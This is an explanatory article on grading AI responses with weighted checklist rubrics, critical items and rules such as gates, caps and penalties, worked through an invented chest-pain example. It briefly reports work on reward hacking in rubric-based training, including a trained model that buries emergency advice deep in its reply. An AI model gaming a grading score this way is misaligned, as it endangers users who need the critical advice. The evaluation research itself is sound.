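# Grading AI responses with must-have checklist items and critical-failure rules

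## How checklist grading works and what a total score can hide

Checklist grading scores responses from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It is used for questions with no single right answer that a program could look up, such as a request for medical advice, a legal problem or a plan for a trip. An expert in the field or another language model first lists what a good response would contain. Each item on the list is called a criterion and has a weight, a number of points that reflects its importance. The criteria and their weights make up the rubric. A language model acting as judge reads the response and marks each criterion as met or not met, and a short calculation turns these verdicts into one score.

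Rubrics come from education, where teachers and examiners use them to state their standards. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of their use with language models, distinguishes three types by level of detail. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgement, an analytic rubric yields a score for each of several dimensions, and an atomic rubric consists of minimal yes/no statements. Checklist grading uses atomic rubrics and is now done on a large scale. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions from the data company Scale AI, 182 professionals produced 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria. The paper compares it with HealthBench, a medical benchmark with 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria.

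In a total score, points for many small merits can outweigh the points for the one thing the user needed. Some graders therefore mark certain criteria as critical items, meaning that failing one is meant to decide the outcome whatever else the response gets right. They then need a critical-failure rule, which sets what happens to the grade when a response fails such an item.

### From one overall rating to many small verdicts

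Until about 2023, people who graded language models automatically mostly relied on a single overall judgement, such as a mark from 1 to 10 or a choice between two responses. A mark of 6 doesn't show what the response lacked. Such judgements are also easily swayed. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (Chen, Mu and colleagues, 2026) lists influences that earlier studies documented, including the order in which the judge sees two candidates, the length of a response, and anchoring, the pull of one rating on the next.

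In *Autorubric*, a paper describing an open-source grading program, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) argue for grading each criterion separately. A judge that considers one criterion at a time is less likely to let a fluent style affect its assessment of the facts. The people running the evaluation can measure agreement on each criterion and find where verdicts are unreliable. Developers can also see which requirements the model missed and work on those.

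A written list does not guarantee a better judge. In *ExecRubrics*, Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026) had Qwen3-30B, an open model, choose between pairs of responses using human-written criteria. On HealthBench questions, it chose the preferred response 52% of the time, compared with 64% for the stronger GPT-5.5 without a rubric. The criteria were general ones for a whole dataset, and the two judges differ in ability, so the rubric alone does not explain the gap. Dhole and colleagues take the result as a sign that written criteria still depend on the model that interprets them.

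### One grading, step by step

Grading starts from a prompt, which is the user's question plus any earlier turns of the conversation. In one PRBench prompt, the user describes a shock to government bond spreads and collateral requirements and asks how to keep the liquidity coverage ratio, a regulatory measure of a bank's cash-like reserves, above the legal minimum without forced asset sales. An expert wrote the rubric for that question alone. It gives 10 points for the correct formula for the ratio, 10 for at least three numerical early-warning triggers, and 7 for advice to use secured borrowing arranged in advance. Akyürek and colleagues told their experts that each criterion should cover one aspect, include everything a grader needs to check it, and be worded so that most readers would reach the same verdict.

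The model under test then writes its response, and the judge scores each criterion 1 if the response meets it and 0 if it does not. Autorubric sends each criterion to the judge in a separate call. For a finance task with 16 criteria, the median in PRBench, the judge would read the same response 16 times.

Some criteria describe faults and have negative weights, so a response meets them by having the fault, and loses points. In PRBench, weights range from −10 to +10, excluding zero. In one of its examples, a response meets the criterion by discussing a section of the US tax code that is irrelevant to the question.

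The last step is aggregation. In the usual formula the grader adds the weights of the criteria that the response meets, subtracts the penalties, and divides by the total of the positive weights:

$$\text{score} = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

Here *w* is the weight of a criterion and *s* is the judge's verdict on it, 1 or 0. Penalties need no separate term because their weights are negative. A response that meets every desirable criterion and commits none of the listed faults scores 1, or 100%. Penalties can push the fraction below zero, in which case clipping raises it to zero.

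Grading methods differ in when they clip scores. Autorubric clips the score of each response. PRBench clips only a model's average over all prompts, and HealthBench does the same, according to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026). For example, a model that scores 75% on one response and −7.5% on another averages 37.5% if each response is clipped, because the negative score becomes zero, and 33.75% if only the average is clipped. Other formulas exist, such as the one in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which gives credit for every fault avoided.

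### The chest-pain example

The following example is invented, and its items and weights are not based on any clinical guideline. A user writes that they have crushing chest pain and asks what it could be. The rubric has ten criteria and no penalties. The one critical criterion is that the response must tell the user to call emergency services now.

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
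|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call emergency services now (critical) | 10 | not met | met |
| Names possible causes of the pain | 5 | met | met |
| Explains which other symptoms are warning signs | 5 | met | met |
| Asks whether the user has any of those symptoms | 5 | met | met |
| Asks about medical history and medicines | 5 | met | not met |
| Opens with a word of sympathy | 2 | met | not met |
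| Sets the answer out under headings | 2 | met | not met |
| Suggests noting when the pain began | 2 | met | not met |
| Gives general advice on heart health | 2 | met | not met |
| Offers to answer further questions | 2 | met | not met |
| **Points out of 40** | | **30** | **25** |
| **Score** | | **75%** | **62.5%** |

A's total score is 12.5 percentage points higher than B's. A is sympathetic, orderly and thorough, but it gives someone with crushing chest pain information about heart health without telling them to call emergency services. B does tell them to call, though abruptly.

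The emergency item already has twice the weight of any other item, but it makes up only a quarter of the total points, so a response that misses it can still score 75%. Suppose the rubric's author raises that weight to *w* and leaves the others unchanged. A then scores 30/(30 + *w*) and B scores (15 + *w*)/(30 + *w*), so B outscores A only when *w* is above 15. To ensure that any response with the emergency advice outscores any response without it, *w* must exceed 30, the total of all the other weights. A scale that stops at 10, as PRBench's does, doesn't allow such a weight.

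The total also hides which points are missing. A third response that gives the emergency advice and meets all four 5-point criteria, but misses the five 2-point ones, would score 30/40, the same 75% as A. Anyone who sees only the scores cannot tell a dangerous omission from a lack of headings and pleasantries. The item-by-item verdicts would show the difference, but a leaderboard usually reports an average of totals over hundreds or thousands of prompts.

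Equal weights make the problem worse. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a question about the capital of France. A wrong response with a heading and a friendly closing outscores one that correctly names Paris, because each of those features counts as much as the right answer. The paper's other example involves overlapping criteria. In a question about longer hours, three criteria describe nearly the same thing, so a response gets credit three times for one recommendation and outscores a more informative response that covers both benefits and drawbacks. In both examples, the ranking can be wrong even if the judge grades every criterion correctly.

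The verdicts on checklist items also do not always determine a winner by themselves. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) gives a travel-planning example in which the weights change but the verdicts on two responses do not. The first response wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under one set of weights, and the second wins by the same margin under another, although both sets are compatible with the rubric as written. A published score therefore depends on the chosen weights as well as on what the response contains.

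### The score as a training reward

Developers use checklist scores both to rank finished models and to train models through reinforcement learning. In this form of training, a model writes several responses to a prompt, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce responses like those that received higher rewards. A computer can check answers and assign rewards in mathematics and programming, but medical advice has no such checker, so a judge can score the responses against a rubric instead.

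Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rubrics as Rewards* with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that wrote 16 responses to each prompt. The rubrics labelled each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall, the last for common errors to avoid. In the version that used a weighted sum, the team gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, so two Important criteria (1.4 together) outweigh one Essential criterion.

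Training with rubrics improved the HealthBench score by up to 31% in relative terms over training in which the judge simply rated each response from 1 to 10. Part of that advantage may come from the stronger models and reference answers used to write the rubrics, since the gain was small over a baseline whose judge could also see a reference answer. The best results came from a variant in which the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating, rather than from adding up verdicts on each item. The experiment is therefore good evidence that writing down the criteria helps, but much weaker evidence for summing the verdicts.

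In training, how the scores rank the responses matters most. If A and B were two of the sixteen responses to the chest-pain prompt, the update would favour A's way of answering over B's. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reproduces a reply that a model trained on a weighted sum gave to a real medical prompt. The advice to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters.

### Compensatory and conjunctive scoring

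The formula above uses compensatory scoring, in which points gained on some items can make up for failures on others. Response A fails the item worth 10 but more than makes up for the loss with a question about medicines and five small courtesies.

For much of a rubric, it is reasonable to let strength on one item offset weakness on another. A reader may accept a thinner account of the causes in return for better questions about symptoms, and partial credit lets the grader separate a fair response from a poor one. The problem is with items that nothing else can make up for. Dhole and colleagues point out that a weighted sum assumes each criterion contributes independently and in proportion to its weight, so it cannot represent a prerequisite or an override. In their example, a patient mentions a penicillin allergy, which changes what counts as a good answer. A response that recommends amoxicillin,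 itself a penicillin, should then receive a penalty unless it includes a warning.

Under conjunctive scoring, a response must meet every one of several requirements, and doing well on one cannot make up for failing another. Examiners in the health professions also call this noncompensatory scoring, which Onishi (2018) explains as having to pass every subcomponent of the examination. If the chest-pain rubric demanded all ten criteria, A and B would both fail, B partly because it lacks a heading. The grade would then no longer show which response calls for an ambulance.

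A more useful version makes only some requirements strict. The grader could require both the emergency advice and a total of at least 60%. The 60% is a cut score, which the *Assessment Glossary* of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) defines as a point on the scale at or above which people interpret or act on a score differently. A now fails despite its 75%, and B passes with 62.5%. Points on the nine ordinary criteria can still make up for one another within the total, but they can't make up for missing emergency advice.

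Many rubrics describe some items as essential, but a response can miss one without automatically failing. PRBench reserves weights of 8 to 10 for "Critically Important" items, which Akyürek and colleagues define as "essential criteria without which the response would fail to adequately address the prompt". Its formula adds the points for these items to the points for all the others, so a response that misses one can still earn the rest. The liquidity task has at least four such criteria, each worth 10 points, and a response that misses one loses only those 10 points.

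## Deciding which items are critical

An item becomes critical when whoever writes the rubric, whether a doctor, a lawyer or a language model, marks it as essential to a response. A mistaken label shifts a weighted sum by a few points, but under a critical-failure rule it can cause a good response to fail or a dangerous one to pass.

Most rubrics describe an ideal response. Akyürek and colleagues told their experts to cover every aspect of a perfect response. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) give much the same instruction to the language model that writes and revises rubrics in their system, *Rubricon*, and ask it to include even supporting details that would merely be nice to have. A critical item, by contrast, is meant to describe the least that an acceptable response must do.

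### Tests for a critical item

A criterion is fit to decide a grade when it meets these conditions:

- A response that fails it is wrong or unsafe.
- Nothing else in the response can repair the failure.
- Every acceptable response would meet it.
- A judge can observe it in the text, and it contains a single requirement.

Whether a failure makes a response wrong depends on the question. Tkachenko and colleagues define a Critical criterion as one that a response must meet to be correct or safe. In their example, the response must say that US regulators have not approved a certain class of drugs for migraine, because the user asked about approval. The same fact would be marginal in an answer about how the drugs work.

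Whether the rest of a response can make up for a missed item depends partly on how the item is worded. In the chest-pain example, a response that never asks about warning symptoms can partly make up for it by explaining them. Nothing makes up for missing emergency advice, but the item should be worded to allow every adequate way of giving it. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) reproduces a HealthBench rubric for a user in labour at a rural health post without a surgery unit. A response can meet one of the criteria by advising the user to contact emergency services, get to a hospital or find someone who can help.

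Rubric writers can overestimate what every acceptable response would contain. Dhole graded physicians' own responses to 300 HealthBench questions against the physician-written rubrics, and the responses earned an average of 0.366 of the available points. Tkachenko and colleagues also found that these responses did not score highly. The judge in Dhole's test was a small model that may have made mistakes, and some of the responses may have been poor. Even so, a criterion written by a physician is not necessarily a minimum requirement. Rubric writers can test each proposed critical item on responses that experts already accept, and reconsider the item if any of those responses fail it.

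Rubricon includes two related tests for criteria that the model adds while revising a rubric. In the "inverse test", the model looks for a response that answers the central question correctly by another valid route but fails the criterion. If it finds one, it drops the criterion or lowers its importance. This test suits critical items well. In the "negative test", the model looks for a response that meets the criterion but gets the central question wrong. If one is possible, the criterion can be Minor at most. This is too strict for critical items, which are necessary for a good response but need not be sufficient. For example, a response can tell the user with chest pain to call an ambulance and then name the wrong causes, so the test, taken literally, would make the emergency advice a Minor item.

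The judge must also be able to check the item from what it sees. In Rubricon, the judge receives the response and one criterion, without the user's question. It can't check "Gives the correct emergency number" unless the criterion states the number. Tkachenko and colleagues also warn against demanding a figure, name or citation that a response could not get from the prompt, from reasoning or from common knowledge. A judge that only checks whether a figure is present will pass a response that invents one and fail a response that admits it doesn't know.

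An item that combines requirements can also fail a response for missing the less important one. If the chest-pain item read "Tells the user to call emergency services now and to unlock the front door", a response that gave only the first instruction would fail. The author should split the item and make only the instruction to call critical. Tkachenko and colleagues allow an item to combine two requirements when neither is useful without the other, as with the latitude and longitude of a place.

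### Omissions, harmful acts and conditions

The emergency item guards against an omission, while other critical items guard against harmful acts, such as telling an untrained person to inject a local anaesthetic. An empty response fails any item that requires something, but it would pass a rubric whose critical items are all prohibitions, as would other unhelpful responses that say very little.

Rubricon uses a model to flag criteria that a weak or evasive response could pass, especially those that begin "Does not". It makes an exception for prohibitions that are necessary for safety, but the model sometimes applies this exception too narrowly. One HealthBench user asks whether over-the-counter medicine is enough for a friend whose throat is swelling after eating peanuts. The system deleted seven criteria from its rubric for this question, including one against reassuring the user that they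 could safely manage the situation at home. After the deletions, the rubric's rank correlation with the physician's rubric across eight responses rose from 0.420 to 0.925.

The ranking improved because some of the deleted criteria had rewarded hedging. One had marked a response down for stating that the friend had anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction, when a rival response said only that the friend might have it. Three other deleted criteria did not separate the sample responses, because every response met them. But a critical item may be there to catch a failure that occurs once in a thousand responses, and such an item will look useless in a small sample. Tkachenko and colleagues argue that future responses are unlikely to contain such flaws and that no rubric can list every conceivable one. That is a fair defence of a ranking tool but a weaker defence of a safety check. The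 system also deletes a criterion if the share of responses that meet it is more than ten percentage points lower for a stronger model than for a weaker one. This rule would delete a must-have item that strong models tend to omit.

Some items apply only under a condition. If the condition depends on the user's question, such as whether the patient mentioned a penicillin allergy, the rubric's author can settle it in advance. Conditions that depend on the response are harder to handle. For a question about access to lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, in rural Nigeria, one Rubricon criterion required any response that mentioned the drug's status as an essential medicine to state that status correctly. A response from GPT-5.2 never mentioned it, and the judge marked the criterion as failed. If the criterion had been critical, this would have been a false fail. Counting an untriggered condition as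 met avoids that error but gives the response credit for something it didn't address. A third verdict, "not applicable", solves both problems if the score leaves the item out.

### What the labels mean and what they weigh

The main labelling schemes define their top label similarly but weight it differently. The table below applies them to the chest-pain example, with the emergency advice at the top level, the four 5-point items at the middle level and the five 2-point items at the bottom. Response A lacks the emergency advice, which Response B includes.

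| Scheme | Labels for desirable content, with weights | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | Essential 1.0, Important 0.7, Optional 0.3 | 81% | 58% |
| Tkachenko and colleagues | Critical 5, Major 3, Minor 1 | 77% | 64% |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Critically Important 8 to 10, Important 4 to 7, Slightly Important 1 to 3 (here 10, 5 and 2) | 75% | 62.5% |

A wins under all three. Rubricon's wording and scoring are the most clearly mismatched. Its guide calls a response that fails any Critical criterion fundamentally unacceptable, but its formula deducts 5 of 22 points from such a response here, less than it deducts for missing two Major items.

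The schemes also differ in how they treat harm. PRBench has three penalty levels that mirror its three merit levels. The worst, Critically Detrimental, runs from −8 to −10 and covers errors that make a response fundamentally invalid, harmful or unethical. These levels let a grader distinguish a lethal recommendation from an irrelevant digression, which the single Pitfall label used by Gunjal and colleagues does not. Rubricon puts requirements and prohibitions on the same three-level scale.

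The wording of an item also matters, because the schemes use opposite conventions. A PRBench penalty criterion describes a fault, so a response that meets it loses points. Gunjal and colleagues phrase pitfalls positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so a response that meets the criterion gains points. Anyone who adds a critical-failure rule to an existing rubric needs to know which convention the rubric follows, or the rule will fail the safe responses.

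### How experts set importance in HealthBench and PRBench

For HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, physicians wrote a separate rubric for each medical conversation, though many conversations share a set of 37 criteria. Each criterion carries a whole number of points, positive for desirable behaviour and negative for failures such as unsafe instructions. HealthBench also sorts its criteria by five qualities: accuracy, completeness, communication quality, context awareness and instruction following.

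Dhole used these levels to test how specific a criterion should be. Judges from the Qwen family of open models were most accurate at picking a physician's response over a bad one when they used criteria written for the particular question. With general criteria, both responses often passed and tied. The test was fairly easy, since a model had produced the bad responses by following rubrics for unrelated questions. Even so, the ties suggest that a broad criterion such as "is accurate" would make a poor critical item.

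In PRBench, experts first chose one of six severity levels for each criterion, then a number within that level's range. Akyürek and colleagues say this order reduces noise and inconsistency in the weights. A second expert reviewed and edited each rubric, an automated check looked for breaches of the writing rules, and staff inspected a random sample by hand. Finally, independent experts marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree", and they agreed with 93.9% of the criteria.

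That percentage concerns whether the criteria were clear and valid. A lawyer can agree that a criterion is both and still think it deserves 5 points rather than 10. To measure agreement on importance, two experts would have to assign levels to the same criteria independently. The boundary between 7 and 8 would need particular attention, because moving an item across it changes the item's weight by only one point in a weighted sum but decides whether one omission fails the response if everything from 8 upwards is critical. The 93.9% therefore can't justify using PRBench's top band as a list of automatic failures.

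### Assigning importance automatically

Experts' time is expensive and many rubrics come without weights, so Yang and colleagues use a language model to derive them. Models tend to give inconsistent numbers when asked to weigh a whole list at once, so the method splits the task into comparisons of two criteria at a time.

For each pair of criteria, the model is given the user's prompt and the full rubric, and picks which criterion should count for more, or neither. It does this twice, with the pair in opposite orders, because models often pick whichever option comes first. If both answers pick the same criterion, the method records it as α times as important as the other, where α is a fixed number above 1. If the answers conflict, or either answer is neutral, the method records the two as equally important, a ratio of 1.

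These ratios form a table **A** with one row and one column for each of the *K* criteria. The method then finds the weights *w* that satisfy

$$\mathbf{A}w = \lambda_{\max} w, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

In words, multiplying the table by the weights returns the same weights, all enlarged by one common factor, λ<sub>max</sub>. When all the comparisons fit together, that factor equals *K* and the weights reproduce every ratio exactly. When they do not, for example because the model ranks X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X, the factor is larger than *K*. The method measures this excess as

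$$\text{CI} = \frac{\lambda_{\max}-K}{K-1}$$

and divides it by the average value for random tables of the same size. If the result exceeds a threshold, the model sees its earlier answers and reasons and compares every pair again. The method keeps the new table only if it is more consistent.

Suppose the model ranks the emergency advice above each of the other nine chest-pain items and ranks those nine equally. The emergency advice then receives α/(α + 9) of the total weight. With α = 2 that is 18%, less than the 25% in the original rubric. Its share exceeds half only when α is above 9. The method can identify the most important item and still give it less weight than the others combined.

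Yang and colleagues tested the weights on six sets of paired responses with known preferences, keeping the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed. The weights raised accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points over equal weights, for example from 72.0% to 76.2% on prompts with precise instructions. They beat the best rival method on each set by only 0.2 to 1.3 points. The team chose α and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark, which may have favoured its method.

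One of the rivals used the four labels from Gunjal and colleagues. It beat equal weights on all six sets, though by only 0.1 points on one. Asking the model directly for numerical weights did worse than equal weights on two sets, so coarse labels seem safer than numbers when a model has to judge importance. Comparing the pairs separately also helped. When the model compared them all in a single request, accuracy on one set of difficult questions fell from 78.3% to 75.8%, slightly below equal weights.

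The derived weights also helped in training. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, had a length-adjusted win rate of 16.7% on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. Training raised this to 19.1% with equal weights and 23.5% with the derived weights. But GPT-4.1 both set the derived weights and judged the benchmark, so part of the gain may reflect its preferences.

These results are indirect evidence about which items are critical. The weights help predict which of two responses people or answer keys favour, but this doesn't show that a response should fail for missing the item with the largest weight. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that the model may lack the knowledge to judge importance in specialised fields such as healthcare, where critical items matter most.

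### Model-written and human-written rubrics

When a model also writes the criteria, it may leave out the critical item. Dhole compared rubrics written by Qwen3-14B, an open model, with those written by HealthBench's physicians. Given only the question, the model missed 56% of the physicians' criteria, and 56% of its own criteria matched none of theirs. When it was first shown physicians' rubrics for similar questions, it missed 41%, and 42% of its own were unmatched, but it repeated itself more.

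These percentages depend on how close two criteria must be to count as a match. With a looser threshold, the share of unmatched model criteria was only 9%, or 3% with the similar rubrics. An unmatched criterion may also be a sensible one that the physician left out. More importantly for critical items, the measure counts every missed criterion equally, whether it concerns tone or urgent transfer to a hospital.

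Scores based on the model's rubrics agreed moderately with scores based on the physicians' rubrics. Dhole reports a rank correlation of 0.43 when the model saw only the question and 0.55 when it saw similar rubrics. The average scores differed far more, at −0.035 with the model's unaided rubrics and 0.366 with the physicians' rubrics.

The rural labour question suggests one reason. The unaided model wrote ten criteria, and five of them describe good conduct but carry negative points. For instance, a response loses 5 points if it "avoids" suggesting home management of complications without professional care. Under the scoring that Dhole describes, a response that met all ten criteria would gain 17 points, lose 17 and score zero. The version written with similar rubrics at hand makes the same mistake at the largest weight, deducting 10 points for avoiding unsafe or unproven interventions. If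 a critical-failure rule treated that deduction as a sign of a severe fault, it would reject responses for avoiding those interventions.

Better procedures reduce the gap. Tkachenko and colleagues had GPT-5.1 draft five rubrics, choose the one that best separated a strong model from a weak one, look for missing criteria and remove misleading ones. To find missing criteria, the model wrote the worst response that would still satisfy the current rubric, and a second reviewer listed what was wrong with it. This step could expose a missing critical item, because a response could omit the emergency advice and still pass a rubric that didn't require it. Across four benchmarks, the rank correlation with expert rubrics averaged 0.43, compared with 0.39 for the best alternative. The comparison was of whole rubrics, so we can't tell from it whether the model labeled the right items Critical. Tkachenko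 and colleagues still recommend that experts review and improve every generated rubric.

In training, model-written rubrics can work about as well as human-written ones. Gunjal and colleagues trained models on HealthBench questions and tested them on 1,000 others. Models trained with physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%. Those trained with model-written rubrics scored 35.9% when the rubric-writing model could see a reference answer and 32.0% when it could not. However, the reference answers gave that model some of the experts' knowledge, and it could still disagree seriously with physicians about a few decisive items despite the similar average scores.

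### When too many items are critical

Rubric authors have an understandable reason to mark many items critical, since almost any medical or legal detail could matter to someone. In a weighted sum, though, each item promoted to critical shrinks the share of the total score that the other critical items carry, and if every item were critical, the weights would be equal again. Suppose whoever wrote the chest-pain rubric promotes the four 5-point items to critical and gives each 10 points, like the emergency advice. A still lacks that advice, but its score rises from 75% to 83%, while B's rises only from 62.5% to 67%.

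A rule that fails a response for missing any critical item has the opposite effect. With the promoted items, A fails for lacking the emergency advice and B fails for not asking about medical history, so the critical label no longer separates serious omissions from lesser ones.

The physician-written rubric for the rural labour question, which Dhole reproduces, comes close to this. Each of its 14 criteria adds or subtracts at least 7 points. By PRBench's bands, which HealthBench does not use, 11 of the 14 would be critical. One criterion adds 7 points for saying that light pressure may help in a prolonged labour, and another subtracts 10 for advising light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions. In a weighted sum, a judge that found both in the same sentence would subtract a net 3 points. If every criterion in the top bands were critical, the response would fail for advice that the same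 rubric rewards.

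## Scoring rules that put critical items ahead of the total

Marking an item as critical affects the grade only if the scoring formula gives that item priority. Several formulas do this, and the chest-pain rubric shows where each one fails. In that rubric, the emergency advice has weight *w* = 10, the nine ordinary items are worth *S* = 30 points in total, and the pass mark *t* is 60%. Response A earns all 30 ordinary points but omits the advice. Response B gives the advice and earns 15 ordinary points.

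Two cruder responses help test the rules. Response C is the single sentence "Call emergency services now" and earns 10 of the 40 points, or 25%. Response D only names possible causes and earns 5 points, or 12.5%.

### A larger weight

The simplest rule keeps the weighted sum and raises *w*. A response that misses the critical item can earn at most *S* of the *S* + *w* points, so it fails whatever else it contains if

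$$\frac{S}{S+w} < t, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad w > \frac{S(1-t)}{t}$$

Here that means a weight above 20 (30 × 0.4 / 0.6). At 20, A scores 60% and still passes. At 21, A scores 58.8% and fails, while B rises to 70.6%.

To rank responses, *w* must be the larger weight derived earlier, above *S* = 30, which puts even C ahead of A. If the rubric also has penalties that add up to *P*, a response could give the advice and still incur all of them, so *w* must exceed *S* + *P*.

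A very large weight causes the opposite problem, because a response can then pass by meeting only the critical item. C passes when *w* is at least *St*/(1 − *t*), which is 45 here, so A and C both fail only when the weight is above 20 and below 45. With a pass mark of 50% or lower, no weight makes both fail.

The rule breaks sooner when there are several critical items. With *k* of them, each of weight *w*, a response that misses only one can score (*S* + (*k* − 1)*w*)/(*S* + *kw*). To push that below the pass mark, the author needs

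$$w > \frac{S(1-t)}{1-k(1-t)}$$

and this works only while *k*(1 − *t*) is below 1. At a 60% pass mark, two critical items would each need a weight above 60. With three, no weight is large enough, because a response that meets two of the three always keeps more than two thirds of the score. The condition for ranking is easier to satisfy. Any weight above *S* still puts a response that meets all the critical items ahead of one that misses any of them.

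Existing rubrics are far from these thresholds. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, examined 60 human-written rubrics for professional and command-line tasks. A language model simulated five expert personas, who voted on which criteria were essential. The team calculated how much of the score a response would keep if it failed one essential criterion and met every other criterion. For the lowest-weighted essential criterion in each rubric, the average was 95%. The equivalent figure for the chest-pain rubric is 75%.

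Essential criteria held 83.5% of the weight on average, but that weight was spread over so many criteria that failing one lowered the score only slightly. In 10 of the 48 rubrics that allowed a comparison, criteria the panel rated as more important tended to get less weight. Human experts might have voted differently from the simulated panel, but only a very strict pass mark would fail a response for a 5% loss.

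### Negative points

A grader can instead leave the weight at 10 and subtract *p* points from any response that omits the advice. A small penalty lowers the score more than the same increase in weight because it does not enlarge the denominator. Response A now scores (30 − *p*)/40 and fails if *p* is above 6. In general, any response that misses the item fails if *p* > *S* − *t*(*S* + *w*).

C scores above A only if the combined difference *w* + *p* exceeds *S*, which requires *p* to be above 20. Setting *p* to PRBench's maximum of 10 would lower A to 50%, which is below the pass mark but still well above C's 25%.

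Larger penalties push scores down to the minimum of zero. With a penalty of 30, A scores exactly 0. D would score −62.5% and a blank page −75%, but clipping raises both to 0. A thorough answer with one dangerous omission then gets the same grade as an answer that says almost nothing.

Clipping has the same effect in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026). For some dimensions, the paper divides 100 points equally among the criteria. A response earns the full share for meeting a criterion, half for partly meeting it and nothing for omitting it, and it loses half a share for an error. The total is then clipped to between 0 and 100. With ten criteria, a response that meets three, makes errors on six and omits one scores 0, as does a response with errors on all ten. The scheme penalizes errors more than omissions, which is often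 sensible in medicine, but it would not catch A, whose only fault is an omission.

Rubrics that contain only penalties need a different formula because they have no positive weights to divide by. Rao and Callison-Burch start the score at 100% and deduct each fault's share of the total penalty weight. If a rubric has ten equally weighted prohibitions, a response that violates only one still scores 90%, even if that violation is critical.

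### A gate to zero

A gate removes the need to find the right weight:

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the response fails any critical item}\\ T & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *T* is the ordinary weighted score. A and D both score 0, B keeps its 62.5% and C its 25%.

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) use gates widely in *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark from June 2026 that tests AI agents on professional computer work. Its most common scoring pattern is "gate-and-score", in which a yes/no check must pass before a measure of quality counts. In one machining task, the agent plans the path of a cutting tool. Software first checks whether the tool would collide with anything or gouge the part. If it would, the task scores 0. Otherwise, the grader simulates the finished part and compares it with a reference at 10,000 points on the surface:

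$$\text{score} = 0.70\,f(0.3\text{ mm}) + 0.30\,f(2.0\text{ mm})$$

where *f*(*d*) is the share of points within distance *d* of the reference. Suppose 80% of the points are within 0.3 mm and all are within 2.0 mm. The part earns 0.86 if the path is safe and nothing if the tool collides. This is a good use of a gate, since an accurate shape in a simulation is worthless if the real machine would crash while cutting it.

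The benchmark has three other patterns, all compensatory: a weighted sum of several measures, an average of yes/no answers, and an average over pairs of agent and reference files. Authors can combine these with gates, as they did with the weighted sum in the machining task.

Some of the benchmark's gates check that the work is complete rather than safe. One task asks for an orchestral transcription as a printable score, a MIDI file and a screenshot of the notation software. An agent exported the MIDI file, but the grader could not confirm the other two, so the run scored 0, with no credit for pitch or rhythm. A missing printable score is a serious omission, but a missing screenshot alone would also have meant a 0, and few musicians would reject a good transcription for that.

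The fullest argument for a gate comes from Maloo (2026), in *KWBench*, a benchmark of 223 professional tasks that test whether a model recognises what kind of problem it faces. Each task has five mandatory criteria, five good-to-have ones and five ideal ones. The score is 0 if the response fails any mandatory criterion, and otherwise

$$0.40 + 0.35\,\bar g + 0.25\,\bar\imath$$

where *ḡ* and *ī* are the shares of good-to-have and ideal criteria that the response meets. If the four 5-point chest-pain items were good-to-have and the five 2-point items ideal, B would score 66%, C 40% and A 0.

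One KWBench task asks for a performance plan for an engineer who has sued a former employer. Maloo argues that a single goal based on colleagues' feedback compromises the whole plan, because the engineer's lawyer could exploit it. Averaging its scores on the other criteria would overstate the plan's value. A polished analysis of the wrong problem may be more dangerous than an obviously poor one, since readers are more likely to trust it.

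On the same benchmark, the highest-scoring model, Claude Opus 4.6, received 0 on 158 tasks but met about 60% of the good-to-have criteria on them. Maloo sees this as a reason for the gate, because without it those points would hide the model's failure to recognise the problem. But the score has to be reported with the separate verdicts, because a developer who sees only the zeros can't tell whether the model missed one insight in an otherwise good answer or was wrong throughout.

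A gate also applies only within a single response. When the grader averages scores over many prompts, high scores on some prompts can again make up for failures on others. If a model fails the gate on 10 of 1,000 prompts, those zeros lower its average by at most one percentage point.

### A cap on the total

A cap lets a response that fails a critical item keep some credit, up to a fixed maximum. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, a benchmark of 100 software engineering tasks, combine caps with gates:

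$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the change fails any gate}\\ \min(T, \kappa) & \text{if it passes the gates but fails a blocker}\\ T & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A blocker is a critical item whose failure caps the score at *κ*, such as 0.60. Gates cover conditions that the software's maintainers would not trade for anything else, such as leaving its existing tests untouched.

Vrdoljak and colleagues kept partial credit because few runs were perfect. Four of the seven models they tested earned full marks on only 1.0% to 3.8% of runs, so pass/fail grading would have made them look almost identical. With partial credit, the four scored between 32.2% and 40.0%. The caps prevent a change that lacks an essential property from earning a high score through everything else it gets right.

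With a cap of 60%, A scores exactly 60% and still passes, so the cap has to be lower than the pass mark. With a cap of 50%, A fails but still outranks C. The cap must be below *w*/(*S* + *w*), which is 25% here, to place every response with the advice above every response without it.

A 50% cap gives the same grade to every response that omits the advice but earns at least 20 ordinary points, while weaker ones such as D keep their own scores. Clipping penalties instead gives the worst failures the same grade. To keep all the failures in order, a grader can multiply their scores by a fixed fraction. Halving them would give A 37.5% and D 6.25%.

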